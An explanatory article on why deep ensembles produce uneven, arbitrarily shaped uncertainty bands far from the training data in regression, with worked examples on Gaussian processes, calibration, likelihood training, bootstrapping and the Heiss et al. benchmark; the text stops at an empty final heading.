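# Deep ensembles for regression: why their uncertainty bands have arbitrary shapes and uneven widths far from the data

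## Regression bands and the two kinds of uncertainty

Regression means learning to estimate a number from one or more inputs, using examples that give both. A deep ensemble does this with several neural networks of the same design, which start from different random settings and train separately on the same examples. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread of those outputs is an estimate of how far off it could be. Researchers usually draw the spread as a shaded band around the average curve. Near the examples, the outputs are close together and the band is narrow. Farther away, the band is often irregular in shape, and it can be much wider in one region without examples than in another for no evident reason.

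We can call this a fault only if we have some idea of what the band should look like where there are no data. One example is enough to work that out. An unknown curve f assigns an output to every input x from −1 to 1, and there are eight training points, at x = ±0.35, ±0.45, ±0.55 and ±0.65. The region between −0.35 and 0.35 is a gap, which means it has no training points but has some on both sides. The regions from −1 to −0.65 and from 0.65 to 1 are extrapolation regions, which lie beyond the outermost training points. The centre of the gap and the two ends of the range are all 0.35 away from the nearest training point.

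Researchers use pictures like this one. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) took noisy points from a sine wave in two separate clusters and checked whether error bars grew between them. In *NOMU*, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) used ten test curves and drew eight noise-free points from each, at random over the range −1 to 1.

### Why many networks fit the same eight points

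Here, a neural network is a formula with many adjustable weights that turns x into a predicted output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the squared differences between the predictions and the measured outputs. A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, a size that Heiss and colleagues used, has about 2.1 million weights. Eight data points impose only eight conditions on those weights, so a vast number of weight settings satisfy all eight, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights. Two networks with different random starts can therefore pass through the same eight points and differ everywhere else.

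*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) calls this training variability and discusses it alongside other reasons to doubt a fitted curve. A different sample of eight points would have produced a different fit, the network design may be unable to represent the true curve, and the new input may come from conditions that the training data never covered. The networks in a deep ensemble share one data set and one design, so their disagreement reflects training variability directly and can serve only as a proxy for the other sources of uncertainty.

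The eight points don't limit how far the curves may separate away from them. Heiss and colleagues formalize this with a worst-case band, which spans, at each x, the lowest to the highest value of any function in a chosen class that passes through all the training points. If the class contains every continuous function, this band is infinitely wide everywhere except at the eight points, where its width is zero. A finite band away from the data therefore requires an assumption that excludes some curves or makes them less likely than others.

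### Model uncertainty and data noise

Model uncertainty, also called "epistemic" uncertainty, is uncertainty about f, which more data would reduce. Two measurements at the same x may also differ, however well we know f. This scatter is data noise, or "aleatoric" uncertainty, and collecting more data does not remove it.

Write a measured output as y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero, has standard deviation σₙ(x) and is independent of f. Write σ_f(x) for the model uncertainty at x, expressed as a standard deviation. Given the training data D, the total variance of a new measurement is then

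Var[y | x, D] = σ_f²(x) + σₙ²(x).

The variances add, so standard deviations of 0.3 for model uncertainty and 0.4 for data noise give a total standard deviation of 0.5. When there are many candidate models, each with its own noise estimate, the noise term is the average of their noise variances and the model term is the variance of their mean predictions. In a deep ensemble, the candidates are the individual networks, called members. The square root of the model term is the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions at one input.

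Extra noise in a future measurement increases only the noise term. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) derives that if every candidate model gains independent noise of variance τ², the noise term rises by τ² and the model term doesn't change. Noise in the training data, however, increases model uncertainty, because a noisy point constrains the curve less.

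The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formula makes it look, because it depends on what the model takes into account. A die roll is pure noise to a model that ignores how the die is thrown, but a model that tracks the throw can largely predict the result. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention. This matters little for bands far from the data, since one can study them on noise-free curves, where the whole width is model uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues chose noise-free test curves for that reason.

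### Priors, posteriors and Gaussian processes

Bayesian statistics turns the necessary assumption into an explicit object. A prior is a probability distribution over functions, fixed before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the data into a posterior:

p(f | D) = p(D | f) p(f) / p(D).

Here p(D | f) is the probability of the observed outputs if f were the true curve, and p(D) is a constant that makes the total probability one. Without noise, the rule deletes every function that misses a training point and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Model uncertainty can now be defined exactly, as the standard deviation of f(x) under the posterior. In the noise-free case, it is zero at each training point and depends on the prior everywhere else.

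For most priors nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. The Gaussian process is the useful exception. It is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and two ingredients fix it: a mean, here zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A kernel that falls off slowly with distance describes slowly varying functions. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, v(x) the list of kernel values between x and each training input, y the list of measured outputs, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix. The posterior mean m(x) and variance s²(x) are

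m(x) = v(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − v(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ v(x).

The second formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the reduction in uncertainty at x due to the training points. The measured outputs y do not appear in it, which *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) attributes to the Gaussian distribution. Suppose one laboratory measures eight outputs that lie on a flat line, and another, using the same eight inputs, measures outputs that jump up and down. With the same kernel and the same known noise, their bands have identical widths, even though their average curves look very different. However, practitioners often tune the kernel to the measured outputs, and the outputs then affect the width through the kernel.

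We can work out the running example by hand with the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the functions vary and the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere. Without noise, the posterior at x depends only on the nearest training point on each side. At a distance d beyond the last training point, the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ). Midway between two training points, each at distance d, it is tanh(d/ℓ), which is always smaller.

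| Place in the picture | Posterior standard deviation, ℓ = 0.35 | Posterior standard deviation, ℓ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At a training point | 0 | 0 |
| Midway between neighbours in a cluster | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Centre of the gap (x = 0) | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Either end of the range (x = −1 or x = 1) | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The band is wider at the two ends than at the centre of the gap, although all three places are equally far from the nearest training point, because the centre has data on both sides and the ends have data on only one. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) shows the same pattern for a smoother kernel and five evenly spaced points. The variance rises moderately between the points and climbs back towards its prior level near the edges.

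They call the extra width at the edge an artifact because they are concerned with algorithms that choose where to measure next. An algorithm that always picks the most uncertain point keeps returning to the corners of the range, whatever the function looks like. For a reader who uses the band to judge where f lies, though, the extra width is correct under the prior, because there is less information at the edge. Heiss and colleagues also expect extrapolation to be generally more uncertain than interpolation, and they expect high uncertainty inside big gaps. They note that neither of the obvious definitions of "distance from the data" meets both expectations. Distance to the nearest training point would treat x = 0 and x = 1 the same, while distance to the interval that the data span would be zero at x = 0.

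The two columns of the table differ only in the prior. Assuming functions that vary four times more slowly nearly halves the uncertainty in the gap. It also changes the relative widths, with the ends 7% wider than the centre of the gap in one column and 27% wider in the other. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) shows a similar narrowing in neural networks, using 30 data points in two separate regions. A prior restricted to slowly varying functions made the band between the regions narrower, which is correct because such functions can't vary much there. A narrow band in a gap therefore doesn't prove overconfidence, since the assumptions may imply it.

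### Coverage, width and likelihood

Priors are rarely known to be right, so researchers also score bands against true values held back from training. Coverage is the share of those values that fall inside the band. Mean width is the average distance between the band's lower and upper edges. A band is calibrated if its coverage matches its stated level. For example, a calibrated 95% band contains about 95% of the values.

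Most methods need an adjustment to produce calibrated bands. This is usually a calibration factor, a single number that multiplies the half-width (the distance from the average prediction to the edge of the band) at every input. The factor makes the whole band wider or narrower but doesn't change the ratio between the widths at two inputs, which is what looks wrong in a deep ensemble's band.

The negative log-likelihood scores errors and widths together. For a true value y, a prediction m and a predicted standard deviation σ, the Gaussian version is

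(y − m)²/(2σ²) + ln σ + ½ ln 2π,

averaged over the test points, and lower is better. The first term grows when the error is large compared with σ, the second when σ itself is large.

Suppose the running picture has ten test inputs. Eight lie close to training points, where the average prediction is off by 0.1, and two lie in the gap, where it is off by 0.8. Three bands, each with a half-width of 2σ, score as follows.

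| Band | Half-width near data | Half-width in gap | Coverage | Mean width | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider in the gap | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.72 | −0.41 |
| Wide everywhere | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Narrow everywhere | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.40 | 5.42 |

Coverage alone does not distinguish the first band from the second, which gets its perfect score by being nearly three times as wide and does not show where the prediction is weak. The third band has the smallest mean width and by far the worst likelihood. If it were labeled an 80% band, it would pass a test of average coverage exactly while missing every true value in the gap.

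Haußmann and colleagues distinguish coverage averaged over all test inputs from coverage at a given input, and note that the second generally cannot be achieved without further assumptions. They also compared four methods, including a Gaussian process and a variant of the deep ensemble, on a one-dimensional example. Inside the training range, the four bands looked alike and their coverage was close to the nominal level. Outside it, the bands differed visibly, and when the test included those inputs, the coverage of all four was clearly off the nominal level.

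### When two empty regions may differ in width

Some differences in width are justified. The band may be wider further from the data, where there is data on only one side, or where the prior allows faster variation. With several inputs, a gap in one that does not help to predict the output need not raise the uncertainty at all. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) therefore places its test gaps in inputs that correlate strongly with the output. The measured outputs can also justify a difference in width if the method learns from them. If the curve swings sharply on the left and is nearly flat on the right, a method that learns this could defensibly draw a wider band on the left. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel of the kind used above cannot make this adjustment.

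In the running example, there is little reason for the band to be wider at one end than at the other. The training inputs are symmetric about zero, so any kernel that depends only on distance gives exactly the same width at −1 and at 1. If a deep ensemble's band is three times as wide at one end as at the other, the difference must come from the training outputs, from assumptions built into the networks and their training, or from chance, because the ensemble has only a few random initializations.

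## Training the networks and computing the band

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that researchers still use, with variations. The paper presents it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which approximate a posterior over a network's weights and are harder to train.

### Two outputs and a likelihood loss

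A regression network normally has one output, the predicted value. In this method, each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) that estimates the data noise at x. A variance must be positive, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the second output through the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵃ), which turns any number a into a positive one. They also add a small constant, such as 0.000001, for numerical stability.

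Training then minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood introduced earlier, summed over the training points, with the network's own μ(x) and σ²(x) as the prediction.

The data contain no measured noise levels, but a network can learn the noise from its errors on the measured outputs. For a fixed error at one training point, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. If many noisy points lie close together and the predicted variance changes slowly between them, the best value is roughly their average squared error, which is a reasonable estimate of the noise. With few points, this estimate is unreliable. If the mean curve passes exactly through a point, the loss there falls without limit as the variance approaches zero, which is one reason for the tiny constant.

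The log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, which means that no predicted distribution scores better on average than the true one. A network therefore can't improve its average score by systematically overstating or understating the noise at inputs like those in the training data.

### Random starts, shuffling and shifted copies

The networks differ in their random starting weights and in the random order of the training points. Each trains independently, so they can all train at the same time on separate machines. The recommended number of networks is five.

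The recipe has one optional step, training on adversarial examples. For each training point, the algorithm finds the direction in which a small change to the input would increase the loss. It makes a copy with the input moved by 1% of the data's range in that direction and the measured output unchanged, then trains on both the original and the copy. This makes predictions smoother close to the data. In the running example, the training inputs span 1.3, so the copies lie 0.013 from the originals, and the centre of the gap is still about 0.34 from the nearest copy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found no significant benefit from this step on their regression benchmarks.

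### From five networks to one band

After training, the ensemble treats its M members as equally likely and mixes their distributions. The mean and variance of the mixture at x are

μ*(x) = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ(x)

σ*²(x) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ*(x))².

The two parts of the variance are the noise term and the squared spread, as in the earlier split.

If five members predict means of 5, 7, 4, 6 and 8 at one input, each with a noise variance of 0.25, the average is 6. The deviations from it are −1, 1, −2, 0 and 2, and their squares add to 10. Dividing by five gives a spread variance of 2, and adding the noise variance gives a total of 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5. The mixture is nearly flat between 4 and 8, but the recipe replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easy to calculate. The 95% interval for a new measurement is 6 ± 1.96 × 1.5,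 or about 3.1 to 8.9.

Researchers differ on the divisor and the multiplier. Dividing the 10 by five gives 2, the exact variance of this mixture. Dividing by four gives 2.5, the usual unbiased estimate of the variance among all the networks the same training procedure could have produced. The multiplier is 1.96 for a Gaussian with a known standard deviation, but a standard deviation estimated from only five values is itself uncertain. Student's t distribution accounts for this and, with four degrees of freedom, gives a multiplier of 2.776.

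| Interval around the average of 6 | Variance | Multiplier | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and noise, dividing by five | 2.25 | 1.96 | 2.94 |
| Spread only, dividing by five | 2 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| Spread only, dividing by five, Student's multiplier | 2 | 2.776 | 3.93 |
| Spread only, dividing by four, Student's multiplier | 2.5 | 2.776 | 4.39 |

The widest of these intervals is 58% wider than the narrowest, although all of them come from the same five networks. Published bands use several of these conventions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), for example, uses ten members without a noise output, divides by ten, and draws the band two spreads either side of the average. Comparing the widths of two published bands therefore requires checking which conventions each one uses.

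When a band is made from the spread alone, the divisor, the multiplier and any calibration factor don't affect its shape, because each changes the half-width by the same factor at every input. A band that is three times as wide at x = −1 as at x = 1 keeps that ratio. Adding the noise variance can change the shape, because the learned noise can vary with x.

### The noise output where there are no training points

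The loss is a sum over training points. In the running example, it has no term for x = 0 or x = 1, so any value of σ² at those inputs gives the same training loss, as long as the fit at the eight training points doesn't change. The network still outputs a variance there, using weights that training adjusted to fit other inputs.

The predicted variances can differ greatly. If the second output is −3 before the softplus function, the variance is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22. If it is +3, the variance is 3.05 and the standard deviation is 1.75. Averaging over the members doesn't necessarily even out these differences, because the largest variances dominate the average. If four members have a variance of 0.05 and one has 3.05, the average noise variance is 0.65, and nearly all of it comes from one network.

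The noise output may not grow away from the data, so it is an unreliable warning that the mean is poor there. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) tested a pair of networks, one for the mean and one for the variance, trained with the likelihood loss. The predicted mean was almost perfect where there were data. The predicted variance was much too small, and it didn't increase outside the data, where the mean was poor. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) reports a similar failure on a noisy curve with a standard variance model, and corrects it by training on artificial inputs placed outside the data.

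Even if the noise output grew in regions without data, it would be the wrong way to represent uncertainty there, because there is no general reason for data noise to be larger where nobody has measured. For a noise-free curve, the correct noise output is zero everywhere. Drawing the noise and the spread as one band therefore combines two poorly determined quantities, and a reader can't tell which of them made the band wide. For studying shapes far from the data, it is better to plot the spread separately.

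### Squared error or likelihood

The older and simpler method gives each network one output, trains it on squared error, and uses the spread of the networks' predictions as the whole uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued against this, and their benchmark results at first seem to support them strongly. On a power plant data set, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 35.8 for five squared-error networks and 22.0 for ten, compared with 2.82 for a single network trained with the likelihood loss and 2.79 for five such networks. On a data set for predicting songs' release years, the 80% interval from five squared-error networks contained only 20% of the test observations. The one clear exception among the ten data sets was naval propulsion, where the squared-error ensembles did about as well or slightly better.

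Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, predicted forest biomass in the Guaviare region of Colombia from satellite features, using estimates from a NASA laser instrument as the training outputs. To isolate the effect of the loss, they trained two ensembles with the same design, each of five networks, one on squared error and the other on the likelihood loss. They removed training areas next to the test areas to keep the test fair, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

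| Measure | Squared error | Likelihood | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage within one standard deviation | 41.8% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Coverage within two | 69.8% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Coverage within three | 82.3% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Standard deviation of error ÷ predicted standard deviation | 10.26 | 1.76 | 1 |

The likelihood ensemble is far better, though it still makes too many large errors for the widths it predicts. The other ensemble's value of 10.26 means that in some places its members made nearly the same badly wrong prediction.

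These comparisons are strong evidence for learning the noise when the goal is to predict new measurements, but they provide little evidence about whether the spread has the right shape in a gap. The test outputs contain noise, which the spread of squared-error networks doesn't estimate. Even a perfect estimate of model uncertainty would fail to cover noisy measurements if there were enough training data to make that uncertainty small. Leaving out the noise output can be sensible when the outputs come from a simulation with no measurement noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, does this and warns that the resulting spread is not automatically the total uncertainty or a calibrated interval.

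The likelihood loss can also make the mean curve worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ at a training point is (μ − y)/σ². If two points have the same error but predicted variances of 0.25 and 4, the gradient at the first is 16 times as large. A network can therefore fit a difficult region badly at first and assign it a high noise variance, after which the small gradients there do little to improve the fit. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) identifies this as a likely reason for poor mean predictions. The paper proposes multiplying each point's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power β, and treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss. At β = 1, the mean trains as it would on squared error, while the network still learns the variance.

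The original benchmarks are mixed on whether the likelihood loss makes predictions less accurate. On a data set about building energy, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 1.61 for the five squared-error networks and 2.09 for the five likelihood networks. On one about yachts, it was 2.78 and 1.58. Any loss of accuracy matters for the band as well as the average, because the spread comes from the members' mean curves. If the networks fit real but complicated variation as noise, each may follow it only loosely, and the mean curves may then enter the neighbouring gap from different directions.

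### How many members

Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, so using five is a compromise between training time and accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg describe five as common in practice, with diminishing returns beyond it. However, most of the evidence for this concerns the quality of predictions, and a stable estimate of the variance requires more networks than a stable estimate of the average.

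*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) gives some idea of how many members are needed. The members of a shallow ensemble share most of one network, so adding more takes little extra compute. On five data sets about atoms and molecules, 32 members were enough for the uncertainty scores, averaged over three random seeds, to stop changing. On one data set, the results were still occasionally miscalibrated with 64. Because these members aren't independent networks, the number 32 doesn't carry over directly to deep ensembles, but it gives little reason to think that five members are enough for a stable width.

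However, adding networks to an ensemble doesn't always improve its calibration. In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) predicted six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile from five flight conditions. They trained ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on 80% of 9,800 points from a regular grid. For each coefficient, they then used held-out data to find the calibration factor that gave the best likelihood. A factor below 1 means the original band was too wide.

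| Members | Average calibration factor | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.186 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 19.4 |

The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed, but with 16 members the bands had to shrink to about a seventh of their width. (In their abstract, Yang and Yee call the trend an "underestimation of uncertainty", but their results show the opposite.)

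They also derive how combining the members changes calibration. The calibration gap for a measured output y is (y − μ)² − σ², which is negative when the predicted variance is larger than the squared error. Averaging the members' predictions makes the squared error lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the spread variance. The mixture formula makes the predicted variance higher than the members' average variance by the same amount. The ensemble's calibration gap is therefore the members' average gap minus twice the spread variance, a drop of 4 in the worked example. If each member's own variance already accounts for its errors, adding the spread makes the ensemble underconfident.

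The algebra is correct, but it compares an ensemble with its own members and doesn't explain why 16 should be so much worse than two. Dividing by M gives, on average, only (M − 1)/M of the true spread variance, which is 50% for two members and 94% for sixteen. That difference would make the spread about 37% wider with sixteen members than with two, whereas the calibration factor changed almost sixfold. A few networks may have given extreme means or variances at some inputs. A larger ensemble is more likely to include one of these networks, and variances are very sensitive to extreme values. The test points also came from the same grid as the training points, so we learn about widths among the data but very little about widths in the gaps.

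Ensemble members can also differ too little. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for data made up of linked items, such as road sensors. Independently trained members ended up with almost the same predictions. In regression, the spread variance was tiny compared with the noise variance, and the members still agreed when the researchers shifted the inputs and the errors grew. Adding more such members would make the band's width depend less on chance, but the spread would still be too small. Whether the width is right depends on how the members differ, which is determined by their design and training.

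### Resampling the data

The spread can't directly show how the fit would change with a different sample. The traditional statistical remedy is the bootstrap (also called bagging when the results are averaged), which trains each member on its own data set. Each data set is drawn at random from the original points with replacement, so some points appear more than once and others not at all.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried training each network on a resampled copy of the data and found that it made performance worse. In a large data set, each copy contains only about 63% of the distinct points, and neural networks usually benefit from more data. They also judged the extra randomness unnecessary, because random starts and shuffling already made the members differ enough. In the running example, a resampled copy would contain an average of 5.25 of the eight distinct points, and about a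 third of the copies would lack the outermost point on the right. Members trained on those copies would extrapolate from 0.55 instead of 0.65. The band would probably become wider at the ends, but partly because each network was trained without some of the useful data.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, found a way to include the effect of the sample without discarding points. They write each member's prediction as the true value plus two errors. One comes from the random measured outputs and is the same for all members, and the other comes from the randomness of training and is different for each. The variance of the ensemble's average is then

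σ_data² + σ_train²/M.

Averaging over more members reduces the second term but not the first. The spread estimates σ_train² and omits σ_data², because an error that all members share doesn't make their predictions differ.

To estimate the missing term, they first train an ordinary deep ensemble and save a copy of each member when 70% of its training is complete. For each member, they then simulate new outputs at the original inputs, using its predicted mean and noise variance, and repeat the last 30% of training from the saved copy. Starting from a partly trained network keeps the result close to the original solution, so the difference between the two versions mostly reflects the changed outputs. The average squared difference over the members estimates σ_data². The final predictions still come from the ordinary ensemble, so they lose no accuracy, but the procedure requires 30% more training.

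Checking whether intervals contain the true curve requires knowing that curve, so Sluijterman and colleagues made artificial versions of eight real data sets. They fitted one random forest (a model made of many decision trees) to the outputs and a second to the squared errors, and treated these as the true function and the true noise. They used the forests to simulate 100 data sets, trained new ensembles of five networks on each, and counted, for each test input, how often the 80% interval contained the true value. Their score is the squared difference between that share and 80%, averaged over the inputs.

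On a data set about the strength of concrete, the score was 0.026 for the bootstrapped ensemble, 0.082 for the ordinary one and 0.33 for plain resampling. The square roots of these scores show that coverage at a typical input was off by about 16, 29 and 57 percentage points. The bootstrapped version had better intervals for the true curve on seven of the eight data sets, and for new measurements on six. Plain resampling also increased the typical prediction error, often by around 20%, which supports the original finding against it. Even the bootstrapped ensemble's coverage was typically off by about 28 percentage points on the Boston housing data, compared with 33 for the ordinary ensemble. The error arose partly because all the members were wrong in the same direction at some inputs.

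The missing term matters more in some problems than in others. Sluijterman and colleagues found that on a large protein data set, the randomness of the outputs contributed most of a single network's variance until there were about 5,000 training points. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training randomness contributed more than the choice of sample, but its experiments include image classification, where the data and networks are very different. For the concrete data, the two parts of a single network's variance were nearly equal, with 6.5 from training and 6.0 from the outputs. Averaging five members would reduce the training part to 1.3 and leave the output part at 6.0. Most of the uncertainty in an ensemble's average can therefore come from the randomness of the outputs, which the ensemble's spread doesn't measure.

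None of this corrects the band in a region without data. The simulated outputs differ from the originals only by the estimated noise, so on a noise-free curve they barely differ, and retraining adds almost nothing to the width, however large the gap in the data. Ian Osband and colleagues raised a related objection to relying on resampling for uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues warn against trusting such intervals where training data are scarce, because the assumptions behind them are bound to fail there, including the assumption that the members have no shared bias.

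### The cubic test

Early confidence in deep ensembles far from the data came largely from one figure. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew 20 training points from the curve y = x³, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and plotted bands of three standard deviations around the predictions. They compared the spread of five networks trained with squared error, a single network trained with the likelihood loss, a network trained with that loss and adversarial examples, and an ensemble of five networks. They concluded that learning the variance improved the uncertainty estimate and that combining networks improved it further, especially farther from the training points.

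That conclusion is plausible, because a single network's band consists only of its noise output, while an ensemble's band also includes the disagreement between its members. But they judged the result by eye. The true noise has a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, so in a correct band all of the widening beyond the data would come from model uncertainty. A plot of the total band can't show whether the widening comes from model uncertainty or from noise outputs that happen to increase there. Checking that the band contains the true curve is also a weak test of its shape, since a band that is far too wide on one side would still pass. With one curve and one set of 20 points, the test couldn't show whether the band would look similar for another curve or after another round of training.

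## The experiment that found arbitrary shapes and uneven widths

Six years after the cubic test, Heiss and colleagues ran a much larger test with ten curves and 500 noise-free training sets for each. They reported that deep ensembles often produced bands of "somewhat arbitrary shapes", and that the widths could differ greatly between regions "with no clear justification". As a standard for what a band should look like, they set out five requirements for any estimate of model uncertainty.

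### Five requirements for model uncertainty

| Requirement | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | The average prediction never lies outside the band | Follows from the definition of a standard deviation |
| Zero width at the data | Without noise, the band closes at every training point | Proved for any prior that allows a curve through the data |
| Growth with distance | The band widens away from the training points, including inside gaps | Argued from what most reasonable priors have in common |
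| Learned distance | Distance depends mostly on the features of the input that help to predict the output | Argued, and not necessary in every application |
| Vanishing | The width tends to zero as training points accumulate, wherever new points keep arriving | Widely accepted, but true only in the limit |

Zero width at noise-free training points follows directly from Bayes' rule, as explained earlier. For Gaussian processes with known noise, Heiss and colleagues also prove that the model uncertainty at a training point is never larger than the noise. With a single measurement, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of σ², the posterior variance at that point is

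1 − 1/(1 + σ²) = σ²/(1 + σ²),

which is always below σ², and further points can only reduce it.

Growth with distance has no such proof, and it can't hold for every prior if distance means |x − x′|. Suppose we know that the curve in the running example repeats exactly every 0.5. The training point at x = 0.35 then also fixes the value at x = −0.15, so Bayes' rule gives zero width there, well inside the gap. Heiss and colleagues allow for such cases by leaving the choice of distance open. In image recognition, for example, a photograph and a copy shifted by ten pixels should count as close, although their pixel values may differ a lot. Leaving the choice open makes the requirement more widely applicable but also harder to violate, because a band that looks wrong under one distance may be fine under another.

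A further requirement is that the distance be learned. To recognise a facial expression, a network has to learn that the mouth and eyes matter and the background colour doesn't. A new picture with a strange mouth should then cause more uncertainty than one with a strange background. This requirement can't be a general law of Bayesian statistics, since a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives an exact posterior and never learns which inputs matter. It also conflicts slightly with the idea that more data always narrow the band. If a region looks flat and a new measurement there falls far off the line, a method that learns from the outputs may reasonably become less certain about the rest of the region, so the vanishing requirement applies only in the limit.

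Vanishing is also the only requirement about absolute width. The other four concern the shape of the band, so a calibration factor can't make a band meet them.

### Ten curves and 5,000 training sets

The curves were an absolute value, a step, a kink, a square, a cubic, three sine curves, and the Forrester and Levy functions, which are standard test problems for optimization algorithms and have several peaks or valleys. Heiss and colleagues scaled all inputs and outputs to the range −1 to 1. In each run, they drew eight noise-free training points and 100 test points at random. Eight random points divide the range into nine pieces of equal average length. The two end pieces are the extrapolation regions, so on average they contained only about 22 of the 100 test points.

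Each deep ensemble had five members with three hidden layers of 256, 1,024 and 512 units. The members had no noise output and trained on squared error. Every training step used all eight points, so the order of the points had no effect and the members differed only in their starting weights.

The comparison included a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, whose scale and length scale could adapt to the outputs, and three other neural methods. These were dropout, hyper deep ensembles and NOMU, which Heiss and colleagues propose in the same paper. NOMU trains a separate part of a network to output the width. All the neural methods had similar numbers of weights, and the five ensemble members had about four million in total.

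They used two scores that don't depend on the overall scale of the band. The first is the negative log-likelihood, computed with the calibration factor that gives the best result on that run's test points. For the second, they raised the calibration factor from zero until the band covered all 100 test values, then took the area under the curve of mean width against coverage. Lower is better for both. If a band has almost no width at an input where the prediction is wrong, covering that value takes a huge factor, which makes the band very wide everywhere else and the second score much worse.

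### What the bands looked like

On the Levy function, the deep ensemble's band had an odd shape around x = −0.75 and was much wider at one end of the input range than at the other. The appendix describes similar behaviour on other curves. One band was clearly wider in one half of the range than in the other, and on the Forrester function the shape looked arbitrary around x = 0.2. On the two-input Styblinski function, the band narrowed properly at the training points but was again irregular where training points were sparse.

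The bands also often did not narrow at training points, for instance to the left of −0.5 on the square curve and between −1 and −0.7 on the Forrester function, which is clearly an error on noise-free data. The spread at a training point is the standard deviation of the members' remaining training errors, so the members can't all have fitted those points exactly after their 1,024 training steps. Calibration makes the error more visible because deep ensembles typically needed a scaling factor about ten times as large as the other methods did to reach the same coverage. With the factor of 15 that Heiss and colleagues used in one plot, a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes a half-width of 0.15. Longer training would probably reduce this problem, but there is no reason to expect it to correct the widths far from the data.

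Dropout fails in a more regular way. It switches off randomly chosen units of a single network during training. The band comes from continuing to switch units off after training and measuring the spread of the resulting predictions, 100 in this experiment. The band consistently had a similar width everywhere. It did not close at the training points and widened only a little away from them. In one example, the width at every training point was over 100 times the assumed noise level. Dropout can be interpreted as an approximate Bayesian method, but Heiss and colleagues conclude from such results that the approximation is poor.

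### Hyper deep ensembles

Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, developed hyper deep ensembles to make the members differ more. Their members vary both in starting weights and in hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the dropout rate or the strength of the penalty on large weights. The procedure has three steps:

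1. Train many networks with random settings, then build a small ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most improves a score on held-out data.
2. Retrain each of the chosen settings from several random starts.
3. Select the final ensemble from these retrained networks in the same way.

Wenzel and colleagues found that this procedure improved on ordinary deep ensembles in image classification, with thousands of training examples. Heiss and colleagues had only eight points, and setting aside 20% for the selection left six for training and two for choosing among 50 networks. The procedure came last on all ten curves by both scores. Its bands could be wide at training points and have zero width in gaps, including near x = −0.75 on the Levy function. They also changed more from run to run than those of ordinary deep ensembles.

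The selection can pick the same network more than once, and copies of one network add no disagreement, which may explain some of the zero widths. Searching for a good penalty also helps little when the data have no noise, because the penalty is already known to need to be small. Heiss and colleagues tried a version that retrained the final members on all eight points. Its bands narrowed better at the data but more often became too narrow elsewhere. The result is weak evidence about how hyper deep ensembles behave with plenty of data, but it shows that making members more varied doesn't by itself make the bands wide in the right places.

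### Scores that favour deep ensembles

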